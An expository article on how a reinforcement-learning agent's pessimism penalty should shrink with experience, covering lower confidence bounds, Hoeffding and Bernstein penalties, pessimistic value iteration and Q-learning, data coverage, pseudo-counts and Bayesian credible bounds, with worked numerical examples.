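# How a learning agent's pessimism should shrink as it gains experience

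## What it means for pessimism to shrink with experience

A learning agent is a system, such as a program that steers a robot, that chooses actions, observes the results and uses them to choose better later. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a robot's sensor readings and a patient's vital signs as examples of states. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and its value is the total reward that an agent following it would collect on average. The agent never observes values directly, so it estimates them from experience, and the estimates contain error.

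A pessimistic agent deals with that error by subtracting from each estimate an allowance for how wrong it might be, then taking the action that still looks best. The estimates improve with experience, so the allowance should shrink. A pessimism schedule is the rule that sets the allowance after a given amount of experience. If the allowance shrinks more slowly than the real error, the agent passes up good actions for longer than it needs to, and if it shrinks faster, it no longer covers the agent's mistakes and the agent becomes overconfident.

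The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state after each action. An MDP with a single state is a bandit, named after the slot machine. The agent has several actions, called arms, with unknown average payouts and has to find a good one. Most of what matters about pessimism can be seen in bandits.

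The case for pessimism also depends on where the data come from. An online learner gathers its own data by acting, so it can try an action it knows little about. An offline learner gets a fixed dataset, such as hospital records, and must choose a policy without trying any actions. The case for pessimism is strongest offline, because the agent cannot test a doubtful estimate before relying on it.

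### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose three actions are all worth exactly zero, and the agent has an unbiased estimate of each, with independent normal errors of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who takes value estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest favours estimates that erred upwards.

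An agent makes worse choices when it has tried some actions far less often than others. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, consider a bandit in which the estimate for an action with N trials has variance 1/N. An action tried only once can easily have the highest estimate because its estimate is so noisy. They call this a spurious correlation, because the agent's choice and the error in its estimate depend on the same data. The agent therefore tends to choose actions it has overestimated.

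Nor does a bigger dataset necessarily help. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two arms, one paying 1 on average and the other 0, both with normal noise of standard deviation one. The dataset holds N − 1 pulls of the good arm and one pull of the bad arm. An agent that picks the higher average gets the bad arm at least 7.5 per cent of the time, whether N is ten or ten million. (For large N the figure is nearer 16 per cent.)

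In a full MDP, the error also spreads between states, because the estimate for one state depends on the estimates for later states. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, uses the maximum of its estimated action values to compute its next estimate. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) attributes the algorithm's systematic overestimation to that step.

The same effect appears in current language models. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. With 16 test items, the final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points. After subtracting the starting instruction's overstatement, the average for the keep-if-better runs fell from 13.6 points to 1.7, about an eighth. If the error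 had shrunk with the square root of the sample size, sixteen times the evidence would have cut it only to a quarter. However, the more cautious acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tried did not beat keep-if-better over whole runs.

### The lower confidence bound

The usual remedy is to subtract more from estimates that rest on less. Let m be the estimated value of an action and n its visit count, the number of times the action appears in the data. The agent ranks actions by

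$$L = m - c\,u(n)$$

where u(n) is a measure of uncertainty that falls as n grows, often 1/√n, and c is a multiplier that sets the degree of caution. The product c·u(n) is the penalty. If the penalty is large enough for L to lie below the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, then L is a lower confidence bound (LCB), and δ is the failure probability. The algorithm that picks the action with the highest such bound goes by the same name. Its optimistic twin adds the allowance instead and picks the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which draws an online learner towards actions it has barely tried.

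In the two-arm example of Chen and colleagues, their penalty at δ = 0.05 subtracts about 3.2 from the estimated value of the arm that has been pulled only once. After the agent has learned the good arm's value well, it would wrongly choose the other arm only if that arm's single payout exceeded 4.2, which is more than four standard deviations above the arm's mean.

A penalty of this kind changes the agent's choice only when the agent has tried some actions more often than others. If every action has the same count, the penalty lowers each action's estimated value by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

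### Validity and cost

What would make a penalty the right size? There are two conditions, and they pull in opposite directions.

First, the penalty must be valid, meaning at least as large as the real error of the estimate. Jin and colleagues require this to hold for every state, action and time step at once, with a stated probability. Second, the agent should lose little when caution makes it pass over good actions. If the penalty is valid, the loss against a good alternative is at most twice that alternative's penalty.

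For a choice between two actions the proof takes three lines. Let A and B have true values μ_A and μ_B, estimates m_A and m_B, and penalties b_A and b_B, and suppose that each estimate is within its penalty of the truth. B is really the better action, but the agent picks A. Then:

- μ_A ≥ m_A − b_A, because A's penalty covers its error;
- m_A − b_A ≥ m_B − b_B, because the agent picked A;
- m_B − b_B ≥ μ_B − 2b_B, because B's estimate is at most b_B too low.

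Chaining these inequalities gives μ_B − μ_A ≤ 2b_B. The factor of two arises because B's estimate may, by chance, be too low by as much as b_B, and the agent then subtracts another b_B.

The main attraction of the method is that A's penalty drops out of the result, so the loss depends on the agent's ignorance of the good action but not on its ignorance of bad ones. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) shows the same for whole policies, where the loss is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and the pessimistic estimate of it. For MDPs, Jin and colleagues bound the loss by twice the sum of the penalties at the states and actions the best policy would visit. A dataset can therefore be good enough even if it covers most of the environment poorly, provided it covers the states and actions that a good policy visits.

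All of this depends on the penalty being valid. If A's penalty is smaller than A's error, the first line of the proof fails and the bound on the loss no longer follows. The penalty should therefore be at least as large as the real error, but not much larger, because excess caution hurts performance.

### A worked example

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the trials of each action be independent. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, then says that the true mean is at least

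$$m - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same inequality, turned round, to put an upper bound on how far a language model violates a safety constraint.) With δ = 0.05 the penalty comes to about 1.22/√n, so c is 1.22 and u(n) is 1/√n. Halving the penalty takes four times as many trials.

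Action A has 100 trials and a mean reward of 0.60. Action B has 4 trials and a mean of 0.75.

| Action | Trials | Mean | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.122 | 0.478 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 0.612 | 0.138 |
| B, if its mean holds | 20 | 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.476 |
| B, if its mean holds | 21 | 0.75 | 0.267 | 0.483 |

An agent that goes by the estimates alone picks B. The pessimistic agent picks A, and goes on picking A until B has 21 trials. (An agent that rechecks after every trial needs a somewhat larger penalty than this one.)

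Twice B's penalty bounds the loss from choosing A at the start, but that bound is 1.22, which is uninformative because rewards cannot exceed 1. We can get a tighter bound directly. B is worth at most 1 and A is very probably worth at least 0.478, so the loss is very probably at most about 0.52. This is still large, because four trials of B are too few to guarantee much.

An agent that always picks A never tries B, so B's count stays at four and never reaches 21 unless someone else supplies the data. Meanwhile, A's lower bound rises as A gains trials. If A's mean stays at 0.60 and its penalty shrinks to almost nothing, B would need 67 trials at a mean of 0.75 to overtake it. An optimistic agent would pick B from the start, since B's upper bound is far above A's.

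The example also shows how a penalty can shrink too fast. If the penalty is still 0.612 at four trials but falls as 1/n, it is 0.024 at 100 trials. For an action that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal chance, the average over 100 trials exceeds the true mean by more than 0.024 about 31 per cent of the time, six times the intended failure rate.

Lowering c does similar damage. The factor u(n) falls because the agent has seen more, whereas c depends on how much risk the designer accepts. Cutting c from 1.22 to 0.61 halves the penalty at every count but raises the failure probability that Hoeffding's inequality allows from 5 to 47 per cent.

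### Four clocks

So far, experience has meant the number of trials of one particular action. In practice, a schedule can measure experience by elapsed time, the total amount of data, visits to the particular state and action, or training steps, and these can give very different estimates of how much experience the agent has.

Elapsed time is the easiest to implement, because the designer fixes the whole schedule in advance. *ANCHOR* (2026), a study of agents that move from offline to online learning, includes comparison runs in which the weight on imitating the old data falls linearly to zero over an interval set for each task. The code for those runs can also reduce the coefficient of conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, to zero. Such a schedule is right if the agent happens to learn at the pace the designer guessed.

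Total data does measure evidence, but a penalty based on it is the same for both actions above. The agent has 104 trials in all, so each action gets a penalty of about 0.12. The penalties cancel when the agent compares the actions, so it picks B based on four trials, just as it would with no pessimism.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves a stronger version of this point using a hidden coin that fixes the outcome in one situation and has no influence on another. If all the data come from the second situation, no amount of them reduces the uncertainty about the first, while a single observation of the first removes it. If a small fraction of the data comes from the first situation, the number of samples needed grows as one over that fraction. Even without this problem, a raw total can mislead because successive observations often resemble one another.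 *SHAPO* (2026) points out that the sample count can then grow much faster than the equivalent number of independent observations.

Only the number of visits to a particular state and action measures how much the agent knows about that pair. Chen and colleagues base their offline algorithm for MDPs on this count. A pair that never appears in the data gets a penalty as large as the whole range of possible values, which pushes its estimated value down to zero, even if the data include a million visits to other pairs.

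Counting visits works only when states repeat. A robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice, so nearly every count would be zero or one, and large systems use a learned substitute instead. One substitute trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and treats a large copying error as a sign of novelty. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) observes that a score based on this error cannot distinguish states that the agent has visited different numbers of times. Another substitute is the disagreement among several separately trained networks. Young proves that in two common training regimes this disagreement depends on the training procedure and not on the actual uncertainty. In one of them, the disagreement falls to zero while the uncertainty does not change.

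Substitutes like these tend towards the last clock, training steps, which can advance without any new evidence. Some methods use this clock deliberately. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains on a fixed dataset, using a second policy that is more pessimistic than the one being learned. The permitted distance between the two shrinks smoothly from 1 to zero during training, on the reasoning that the learned policy improves and needs less pessimism. This reasoning is partly right, because training steps do reduce the error that comes from the network's failure to fit the data it has. But they don't reduce the error that comes from missing data. A hundred passes over the same hospital records help the network fit those records but add no information about the treatments they leave out.

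## Penalties computed from visit counts

The worked example took its penalty from Hoeffding's inequality, and the square root of n comes from there too. Take n independent rewards between 0 and 1, with true mean μ and observed mean m. For any positive number λ, the chance that m exceeds μ by ε or more is at most the average of exp(λn(m − μ)) divided by exp(λnε), because a positive quantity cannot often be many times its own average. Independence turns that average into a product of n factors, one for each reward, and Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8). The chance is therefore at most exp(nλ²/8 − λnε), and λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible:

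$$P(m \ge \mu + \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the penalty √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The penalty shrinks as 1/√n because independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √n, and averaging divides that sum by n.

Hoeffding's inequality uses the range of the rewards but ignores how much they vary within it. An action that always pays between 0.49 and 0.51 gets the same penalty as a coin flip between 0 and 1. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well. Since the agent doesn't know the true variance, it needs an empirical version, which Chen and colleagues give for errors in both directions. For a lower bound alone, the penalty is

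$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where v is the variance of the observed rewards. The first term falls as 1/√n and the second as 1/n. With δ = 0.05 the penalties are:

| Trials | Hoeffding | Bernstein, v = 0.25 | Bernstein, v = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.387 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.223 | 0.114 |
| 1,000 | 0.0387 | 0.0516 | 0.0172 |
| 10,000 | 0.0122 | 0.0144 | 0.0036 |

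Bernstein's penalty is always larger than Hoeffding's at a variance of 0.25, the largest possible for rewards between 0 and 1. At a variance of 0.01, it is slightly smaller by 100 trials and less than a third of the size by 10,000. It also falls faster at this variance. Hoeffding's penalty shrinks by a factor of 3.2 for every tenfold increase in trials, while Bernstein's, in the last column, shrinks by factors of 9, 7 and 5. The 1/n term dominates until n reaches about 10/v, which is 1,000 trials here, and then the fall slows towards 1/√n. So a penalty can safely fall at close to 1/n for a while, but only if the rewards vary little and the penalty starts much higher.

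The 1/n term makes the penalty large at first, but it allows for rare outcomes that the data haven't shown yet. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Ten trials will all give 1 about 60 per cent of the time. The observed variance is then zero, so the penalty would also be zero without the 1/n term, even though the estimate is too high by 0.05.

### What repeated checking costs

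Each figure in the table holds for one action at one moment. An agent that compares ten actions relies on ten bounds, and if each fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 50 per cent. The usual remedy is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For all A bounds to hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent allows each a failure probability of δ/A, and ln(1/δ) in the penalty becomes ln(A/δ). Because of the logarithm, going from one action to a thousand raises the penalty by only 82 per cent.

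Time is harder to deal with, because a running agent may check its bounds indefinitely. If c is fixed, a penalty of c/√n will eventually fail with certainty for any action whose rewards vary. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about sums of independent random quantities, according to which errors of order √(ln ln n / n) keep recurring. A simple solution is to spend the failure probability in instalments. Let the bound at step t fail with probability at most δ_t = δ_0/t². The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64, so the total over all time is at most 1.64δ_0, and δ_0 = 0.0304 keeps it to 5 per cent. The penalty becomes

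$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t + \ln(1/\delta_0)}{2n}}$$

Here n counts trials of one action, while t counts all the agent's steps. If the agent stops trying an action, the penalty grows because t keeps increasing while n stays fixed. For an action with 100 trials, the penalty is 0.29 at step one thousand, 0.39 at step one million and 0.47 at step one billion. This growth is useful in a UCB agent, because the upper bound of a neglected action slowly rises until the agent tries it again. In an LCB agent, the lower bound slowly falls, which gives the agent even less reason to return to the action.

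The agent can avoid this growth in an environment that doesn't change, because old evidence about an action stays as good as it was. It can base the allowed error probability on the action's own count, with δ_n = δ_0/n². The bounds then hold for every n at once, and therefore at every moment, however the agent chooses its actions. A family of bounds with this property is called a confidence sequence. For a single action, this one has a penalty of 0.25 at 100 trials and 0.033 at 10,000, about two to three times the penalty for a single check. More refined confidence sequences replace ln n with ln ln n, and the law of the iterated logarithm rules out a penalty that shrinks faster. In the earlier two-action example, the agent would need 34 trials of B, rather than 21, before B overtook A.

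An offline learner can check its bounds just once, but its penalties may still grow with the total amount of data. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) use the penalty √(ln(2A/δ)/(2n)) for bandits, where the 2 inside the logarithm covers errors in both directions. They set δ to 1/N, where N is the size of the dataset, so that the rare failures of the bounds add only about 1/N to the expected loss. An action's penalty therefore rises when data arrive about other actions. If one of two actions has 100 trials, its penalty is 0.20 when N is a thousand and 0.28 when N is a million.

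### Pessimistic value iteration

In an MDP, each estimate also includes the estimated value of the next state. Jin and colleagues deal with this in pessimistic value iteration, which works backwards through an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1:

1. Set the value of every state after the last step to zero.
2. At step h, starting with h = H, estimate from the data the average reward for each state and action plus the average value of the next state.
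3. Subtract the penalty Γ_h(s, a).
4. Raise the result to zero if it is negative, and lower it to H − h + 1 if it is above that, since the agent can't collect more in the steps that remain.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and record that result as the state's value. Then move back one step and repeat from step 2.

The value of a state therefore includes the penalties for everything the agent expects to do afterwards. A state with plenty of data can still get a low value if every route from it leads to states with little data.

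If the penalties are valid, the bound from the previous section applies. For a starting state x it is

$$V^{*}(x) - V^{\hat\pi}(x) \le 2\sum_{h=1}^{H} E_{\pi^{*}}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h) \mid s_1 = x\right]$$

where V* is the value of the optimal policy π*, and the average is over the states and actions that π* would visit. The reason is an identity that splits the loss into three parts. Define the shortfall at a state and action as the amount by which the algorithm's estimate lies below the true average of the reward plus the next state's estimated value. The loss equals the shortfalls summed along the optimal policy's path, minus the shortfalls summed along the learned policy's path, plus a term for any failure to choose the action with the highest estimate. This last term is never positive here, because the algorithm always chooses that action.

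With valid penalties, every shortfall lies between zero and 2Γ_h(s, a). The sum of shortfalls along the learned policy's path then cannot increase the loss, so the loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the optimal path. Without penalties, the learned policy tends to choose overestimated actions, which can make the sum along its path negative and increase the loss.

When a problem has no fixed last step, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ below 1, which gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The algorithm repeats its backward step until the values settle. If it uses the same data each time, the values depend on the transitions it is averaging over, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover that case. Rashidinejad and colleagues avoid this by splitting the dataset and using a fresh portion in each round. Chen and colleagues use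 all the data in every round and prove, with more work, that a Bernstein-type penalty still covers the error.

### Pessimistic Q-learning

Value iteration of this kind stores an estimate of where each action leads. Q-learning needs only a running estimate of each action's value, which it corrects one observation at a time. Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a penalty in each correction. Suppose a record shows that action a in state s at step h earned reward r and led to state s′. The algorithm adds one to the visit count n for that state, action and step, and then updates the estimate:

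$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta_n)\,Q_h(s,a) + \eta_n\left[r + V_{h+1}(s') - b_n\right]$$

The learning rate and penalty are

$$\eta_n = \frac{H+1}{H+n}, \qquad b_n = c_b\sqrt{\frac{H^3\iota^2}{n}}, \qquad \iota = \ln\frac{SAT}{\delta}$$

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, T is the number of recorded steps and c_b is a constant. All estimates start at zero. After each update the algorithm raises the state's value V_h(s) to the highest estimate among its actions, if that is an increase, and it never lowers a value. This is safe because, as long as the penalties are valid, every earlier value was also a lower bound.

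The learning rate is 1 at the first visit, so the first observation replaces the initial zero. After that, the rate falls more slowly than the 1/n of a plain average. With H = 10 it is still 0.1 at the hundredth visit, when a plain average would use 0.01, and in the long run about 69 per cent of the weight falls on the most recent tenth of visits. Later observations should get more weight because they use better estimates of the next state's value. Early estimates are far too low because they started at zero and took the largest penalties, and the learning rate lets both effects fade.

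The drawback of giving recent visits more weight is that the average becomes noisier, about as noisy as a plain average of n/H visits. This accounts for one of the three factors of H in the penalty. The other two come from the range of the values, which is up to H. The penalty for a state-action pair still falls as 1/√n. But ι includes T, so a pair with the same number of visits gets a slightly larger penalty in a larger dataset.

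Shi and colleagues show that, for a given accuracy, the algorithm needs at most about H² times as much data as the theoretical minimum, or 100 times as much for a ten-step episode. A second version of their algorithm removes this factor when the target error is at most 1/H. It keeps a reference copy of the values and averages that copy over many observations. It then uses the noisier recent observations only to estimate the usually small difference between the current values and the reference.

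### How errors compound over the horizon

A longer horizon increases the total penalty. Each step's penalty is larger, because the estimate at that step includes all later rewards and so has a wider range, and there are more steps whose penalties add up.

Take a ten-step episode in which the data contain n visits to every state and action on the optimal path. At step h the quantity to be estimated lies between 0 and 11 − h, so Hoeffding's penalty at δ = 0.05 is 1.22 × (11 − h)/√n. Over ten steps the penalties add up to about 67/√n, and the guarantee doubles this to 135/√n. Keeping the loss below 1, a tenth of the largest possible total reward, takes about 18,000 visits to each state and action on the path. In a bandit, 600 trials of the best action are enough to keep the loss below a tenth of the reward range. (Both figures leave out the union bounds.)

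Using Bernstein's inequality reduces the amount of data needed. Hoeffding's penalty allows for the next state's value to vary as much as possible at every step, which can't happen. For a fixed policy, the variances from successive steps add up to the variance of the total reward, which is limited, so if the value varies a lot at one step it must vary less at others. In discounted problems, the data requirement of Rashidinejad and colleagues grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁵. The Bernstein-based method of Chen and colleagues reduces this to 1/(1 − γ)³, which matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.9, an effective horizon of ten steps, that is a hundred times less data. Using the variance accounts for half of the improvement in the exponent, and reusing the whole dataset in every round accounts for the other half.

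### How well the data cover one good policy

The guarantees so far depend on the penalties along the optimal path, and these depend on how often the dataset visits that path. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with the single-policy concentrability coefficient, or coverage coefficient:

$$C^{*} = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

Here d*(s, a) is the share of time the optimal policy spends taking action a in state s (with later steps discounted), and μ(s, a) is the share of the data on that pair. If the optimal policy produced the data, C* is 1. In a bandit, C* is one over the best action's share of the data, so it is 100 if that share is 1 per cent. C* depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy, whereas older analyses required the data to cover every policy the agent might consider. The algorithm doesn't need to know the value of C*.

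For bandits the rate follows directly from the two-action argument in the previous section. The loss is at most twice the best action's penalty, and with high probability the best action has at least N/(2C*) trials. Substituting that count into the penalty gives a loss of at most

$$2\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\ln(2A/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, provided N is at least 8C* ln(1/δ). With two actions, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, the bound is 0.06 if the best action makes up half the data and 0.42 if it makes up 1 per cent.

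The table gives the rates for all three settings that Rashidinejad and colleagues study, leaving out constants and logarithms. A contextual bandit has several states, and the agent's action affects its reward but not the next state.

| Setting | Loss of the pessimistic algorithm | Lower limit for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, C* at least 2 | √(C*/N) | √(C*/N) |
| Bandit, C* between 1 and 2 | √(C*/N) | falls exponentially with N |
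| Contextual bandit | √(S(C* − 1)/N) + S/N | the same |
| MDP, C* well above 1 | √(SC*/((1 − γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C* − 1)/((1 − γ)³N)) + S/((1 − γ)²N) |
| MDP, C* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1 − γ)⁴N) | S/((1 − γ)²N) |

In most of these cases the loss falls as 1/√N, like the penalty, but it falls as 1/N when the data come almost entirely from the optimal policy. The remaining loss then comes mostly from states where the dataset happens not to contain the best action. The second row is an exception to the success of pessimism, because picking the most common action does far better than pessimism if the best action makes up more than half the data.

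These rates assume that C* stays the same as N grows, which means that new data arrive in the same proportions as the old. If the proportions change, N can grow without limit without improving the guarantee. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records of two treatments, and ten are of the better one. Then C* is 100 and C*/N is 0.1. If the hospital adds 999,000 records of the other treatment, N rises to a million and C* rises to 100,000, so C*/N is still 0.1. The penalty for the better treatment still depends on the same ten records, and it rises slightly if it includes the logarithm of N. A pessimistic agent that acts online can produce such a dataset by itself, as in the earlier two-action example.

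In an MDP, a single rarely visited step can keep the total penalty high. Suppose nine of the ten steps on the optimal path have 10,000 visits each and the tenth has 25. If the values at every step have a range of 1, the first nine penalties add up to 0.11 and the tenth is 0.24. More data on those nine steps can reduce the total by at most 0.11.

If the optimal policy does something that never appears in the data, C* is infinite. Steier notes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. Pessimism still gives a weaker guarantee. For bandits, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that their bound holds against any action the data cover, so the agent does nearly as well as the best of those actions.

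### Pseudo-counts for large state spaces

Exact counts are of little use when states rarely repeat. A pseudo-count replaces n in the penalty and also reflects visits to similar states.

One way to get a pseudo-count uses a density model, which assigns a probability to each state on the basis of the states it has been trained on. Let ρ be the probability of a state before the model trains on one more example of it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. If these were plain frequencies, they would be k/t and (k + 1)/(t + 1), where k is the number of visits to the state and t is the total. Solving for k gives

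$$k = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more example of a state raises the model's probability for that state from 0.0100 to 0.0109, the pseudo-count is 11. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, the pseudo-count is 99. A small change suggests that the model has already been trained on many similar states.

The formula produces a penalty whether or not the density model's measure of similarity is related to reward. A driving agent's model may treat a junction with a red light as almost the same as one with a green light, because the two images differ in only a few pixels. After many green lights, the model would then give the red-light state a high pseudo-count, and the penalty for driving on would be too small. Conversely, moving leaves in the background can make every image register as new, so the penalty stays high at a junction the agent has crossed thousands of times. Unless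 the model includes the action, the pseudo-count also measures visits to a state rather than trials of an action in that state.

The penalty that Jin and colleagues use for linear MDPs works like a pseudo-count and comes with a proof. In a linear MDP, the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of a known list of features φ(s, a). The penalty is

$$\Gamma(s,a) = \beta\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}$$

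where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data. The multiplier β grows in proportion to the number of features and the horizon. If every state and action has a feature of its own, the penalty reduces to β/√(n + 1), which is an ordinary count-based penalty.

When states and actions share features, a pair can get a high pseudo-count without a single visit. Suppose the data contain 100 visits to a pair with features (1, 0) and 100 to a pair with features (0, 1). A third pair, with features (0.6, 0.8), never appears. Its penalty is β/√101, the same as for the two pairs with 100 visits each. If the linear model is correct, the small penalty is justified, because the first two pairs determine everything about the third. But if the third pair's reward also depends on something the features leave out, its estimate could be wrong by the whole range of rewards. More visits to the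 first two pairs would keep shrinking the penalty without reducing that error.

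## Penalties computed from a Bayesian posterior

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that the rewards are independent and lie within a known range. A Bayesian agent assumes more, because it starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of an action before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each value by the probability of the data under that value, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. A lower credible bound is a low percentile of the posterior. If the 5th percentile is 0.35, the agent assigns 95 per cent probability to the true value being above 0.35.

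### A success-or-failure example

Suppose an action either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0, with an unknown success rate p. The usual prior for p is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

If the prior on the success rate p is Beta(a, b), observing s successes and f failures multiplies its density by p^s(1 − p)^f, up to a normalizing constant, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f). The posterior mean is (a + s)/(a + b + s + f), so a and b act as counts of earlier successes and failures. The Beta(1, 1) prior gives every success rate the same density.

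In the table, the prior is flat and 60 per cent of trials succeed. The last column is Hoeffding's lower bound at δ = 0.05.

| Trials | Posterior | Mean | 5th percentile | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.583 | 0.350 | 0.213 |
| 100 | Beta(61, 41) | 0.598 | 0.517 | 0.478 |
| 1,000 | Beta(601, 401) | 0.600 | 0.574 | 0.561 |

The penalty is the gap between the posterior mean and the 5th percentile, which is 0.233, 0.081 and 0.026 in successive rows. In the last two rows, it is about two-thirds of Hoeffding's penalty. Hoeffding's penalty is larger mostly because its formula overstates how often large errors occur, whereas the Beta posterior is exact for this model. Variance explains little of the difference, since a success rate of 0.6 has nearly the largest variance possible.

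Like the 1/n term in Bernstein's penalty, the posterior allows for outcomes the data haven't shown. After ten successes in ten trials, the posterior is Beta(11, 1), with a 5th percentile of 0.76. After a hundred straight successes, the 5th percentile is 0.97. The penalty has then fallen by a factor of eight, close to the 1/n rate that Bernstein's penalty follows when rewards barely vary.

### How a strong prior changes the pace

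A prior with large a and b has the same effect as many earlier trials, whether or not those trials took place. The next table gives the 5th percentile for the same data under three priors. The sceptical prior is equivalent to 100 trials with 20 successes, and the favourable one to 100 trials with 80 successes.

| Trials | Flat, Beta(1, 1) | Sceptical, Beta(20, 80) | Favourable, Beta(80, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
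| 10 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Suppose the agent also has a fallback worth exactly 0.5, and takes the uncertain action only when its lower bound is higher than that. If 60 per cent of trials succeed, the agent needs about 70 trials with the flat prior, 150 with Hoeffding's bound and 500 with the sceptical prior. With the favourable prior it takes the action from the start. That is the right choice at a success rate of 0.6, but at a rate of 0.4 the agent would keep choosing the worse action for about 165 trials.

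Both strong priors make the posterior narrow. After ten trials, the 5th percentile is less than 0.07 below the mean under either prior, compared with 0.233 under the flat prior. The sceptical agent is cautious because its posterior is centred too low, and the favourable agent is overconfident because its posterior is centred too high, but the size of the penalty doesn't indicate either error.

### When the prior stops mattering

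The values in the table's three columns get closer together as the data accumulate. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem generalizes this. Informally, with enough data the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate (the parameter value that makes the data most probable), and its standard deviation shrinks as 1/√n. For a success rate, it is about √(p(1 − p)/n). The prior's effect disappears, and the 5th percentile of the posterior becomes an ordinary lower confidence bound.

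The classical theorem needs several conditions:

- The model is correct for some value of its parameters, and the number of parameters stays fixed.
- The observations are independent draws from the same distribution.
- Different parameter values predict different data, the predictions change smoothly with the parameters, and the data carry information about every parameter.
- The true value is not at the edge of the possible range, and the prior density is continuous and above zero there.

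The last condition rules out a prior that gives no probability to the truth, because no amount of data can raise a probability from zero. It also rules out an action that always succeeds, whose success rate is at the edge of the range. (This is why the penalty fell faster than 1/√n in the run of successes above.)

An agent that gathers its own data breaks the second condition, since earlier results affect which action it tries next. *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* (Du, Nair and Janson, 2025) proved that the posterior still becomes normal in bandits, provided the number of trials of every action grows without limit. But convergence can be very slow, because efficient bandit algorithms try an inferior action a number of times that grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so after a million steps an inferior action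 may have only a few dozen trials, and a prior worth 100 trials would still dominate its posterior.

An LCB agent may not meet the condition. In the earlier two-action example, the agent never tries B again after its fourth trial, so the prior for B has a permanent influence.

### Fixed percentile or fixed penalty

A designer who fixes the percentile doesn't need a separate pessimism schedule. Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, give the update for normally distributed rewards and a normal prior. For a single action with reward variance σ² and prior variance σ₀², the posterior variance after n trials is

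$$\sigma_n^2 = \frac{1}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2}$$

The lower credible bound is the posterior mean minus zσ_n, where z depends only on the chosen percentile and is 1.645 for the 5th percentile. The penalty is therefore zσ/√(n + k), where k = σ²/σ₀² is the number of trials that would carry as much weight as the prior. When n is much larger than k, the penalty is approximately c/√n, with c = zσ.

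If the penalty is held fixed instead, the agent becomes steadily more cautious in terms of probability, though the designer may think of its caution as constant. In the flat-prior example, the penalty after ten trials is 0.233, and the posterior probability that the true rate lies below the bound is 5 per cent. If the penalty stays at 0.233, that probability falls to about one in a million after 100 trials and to less than one in 10⁴⁰ after 1,000.

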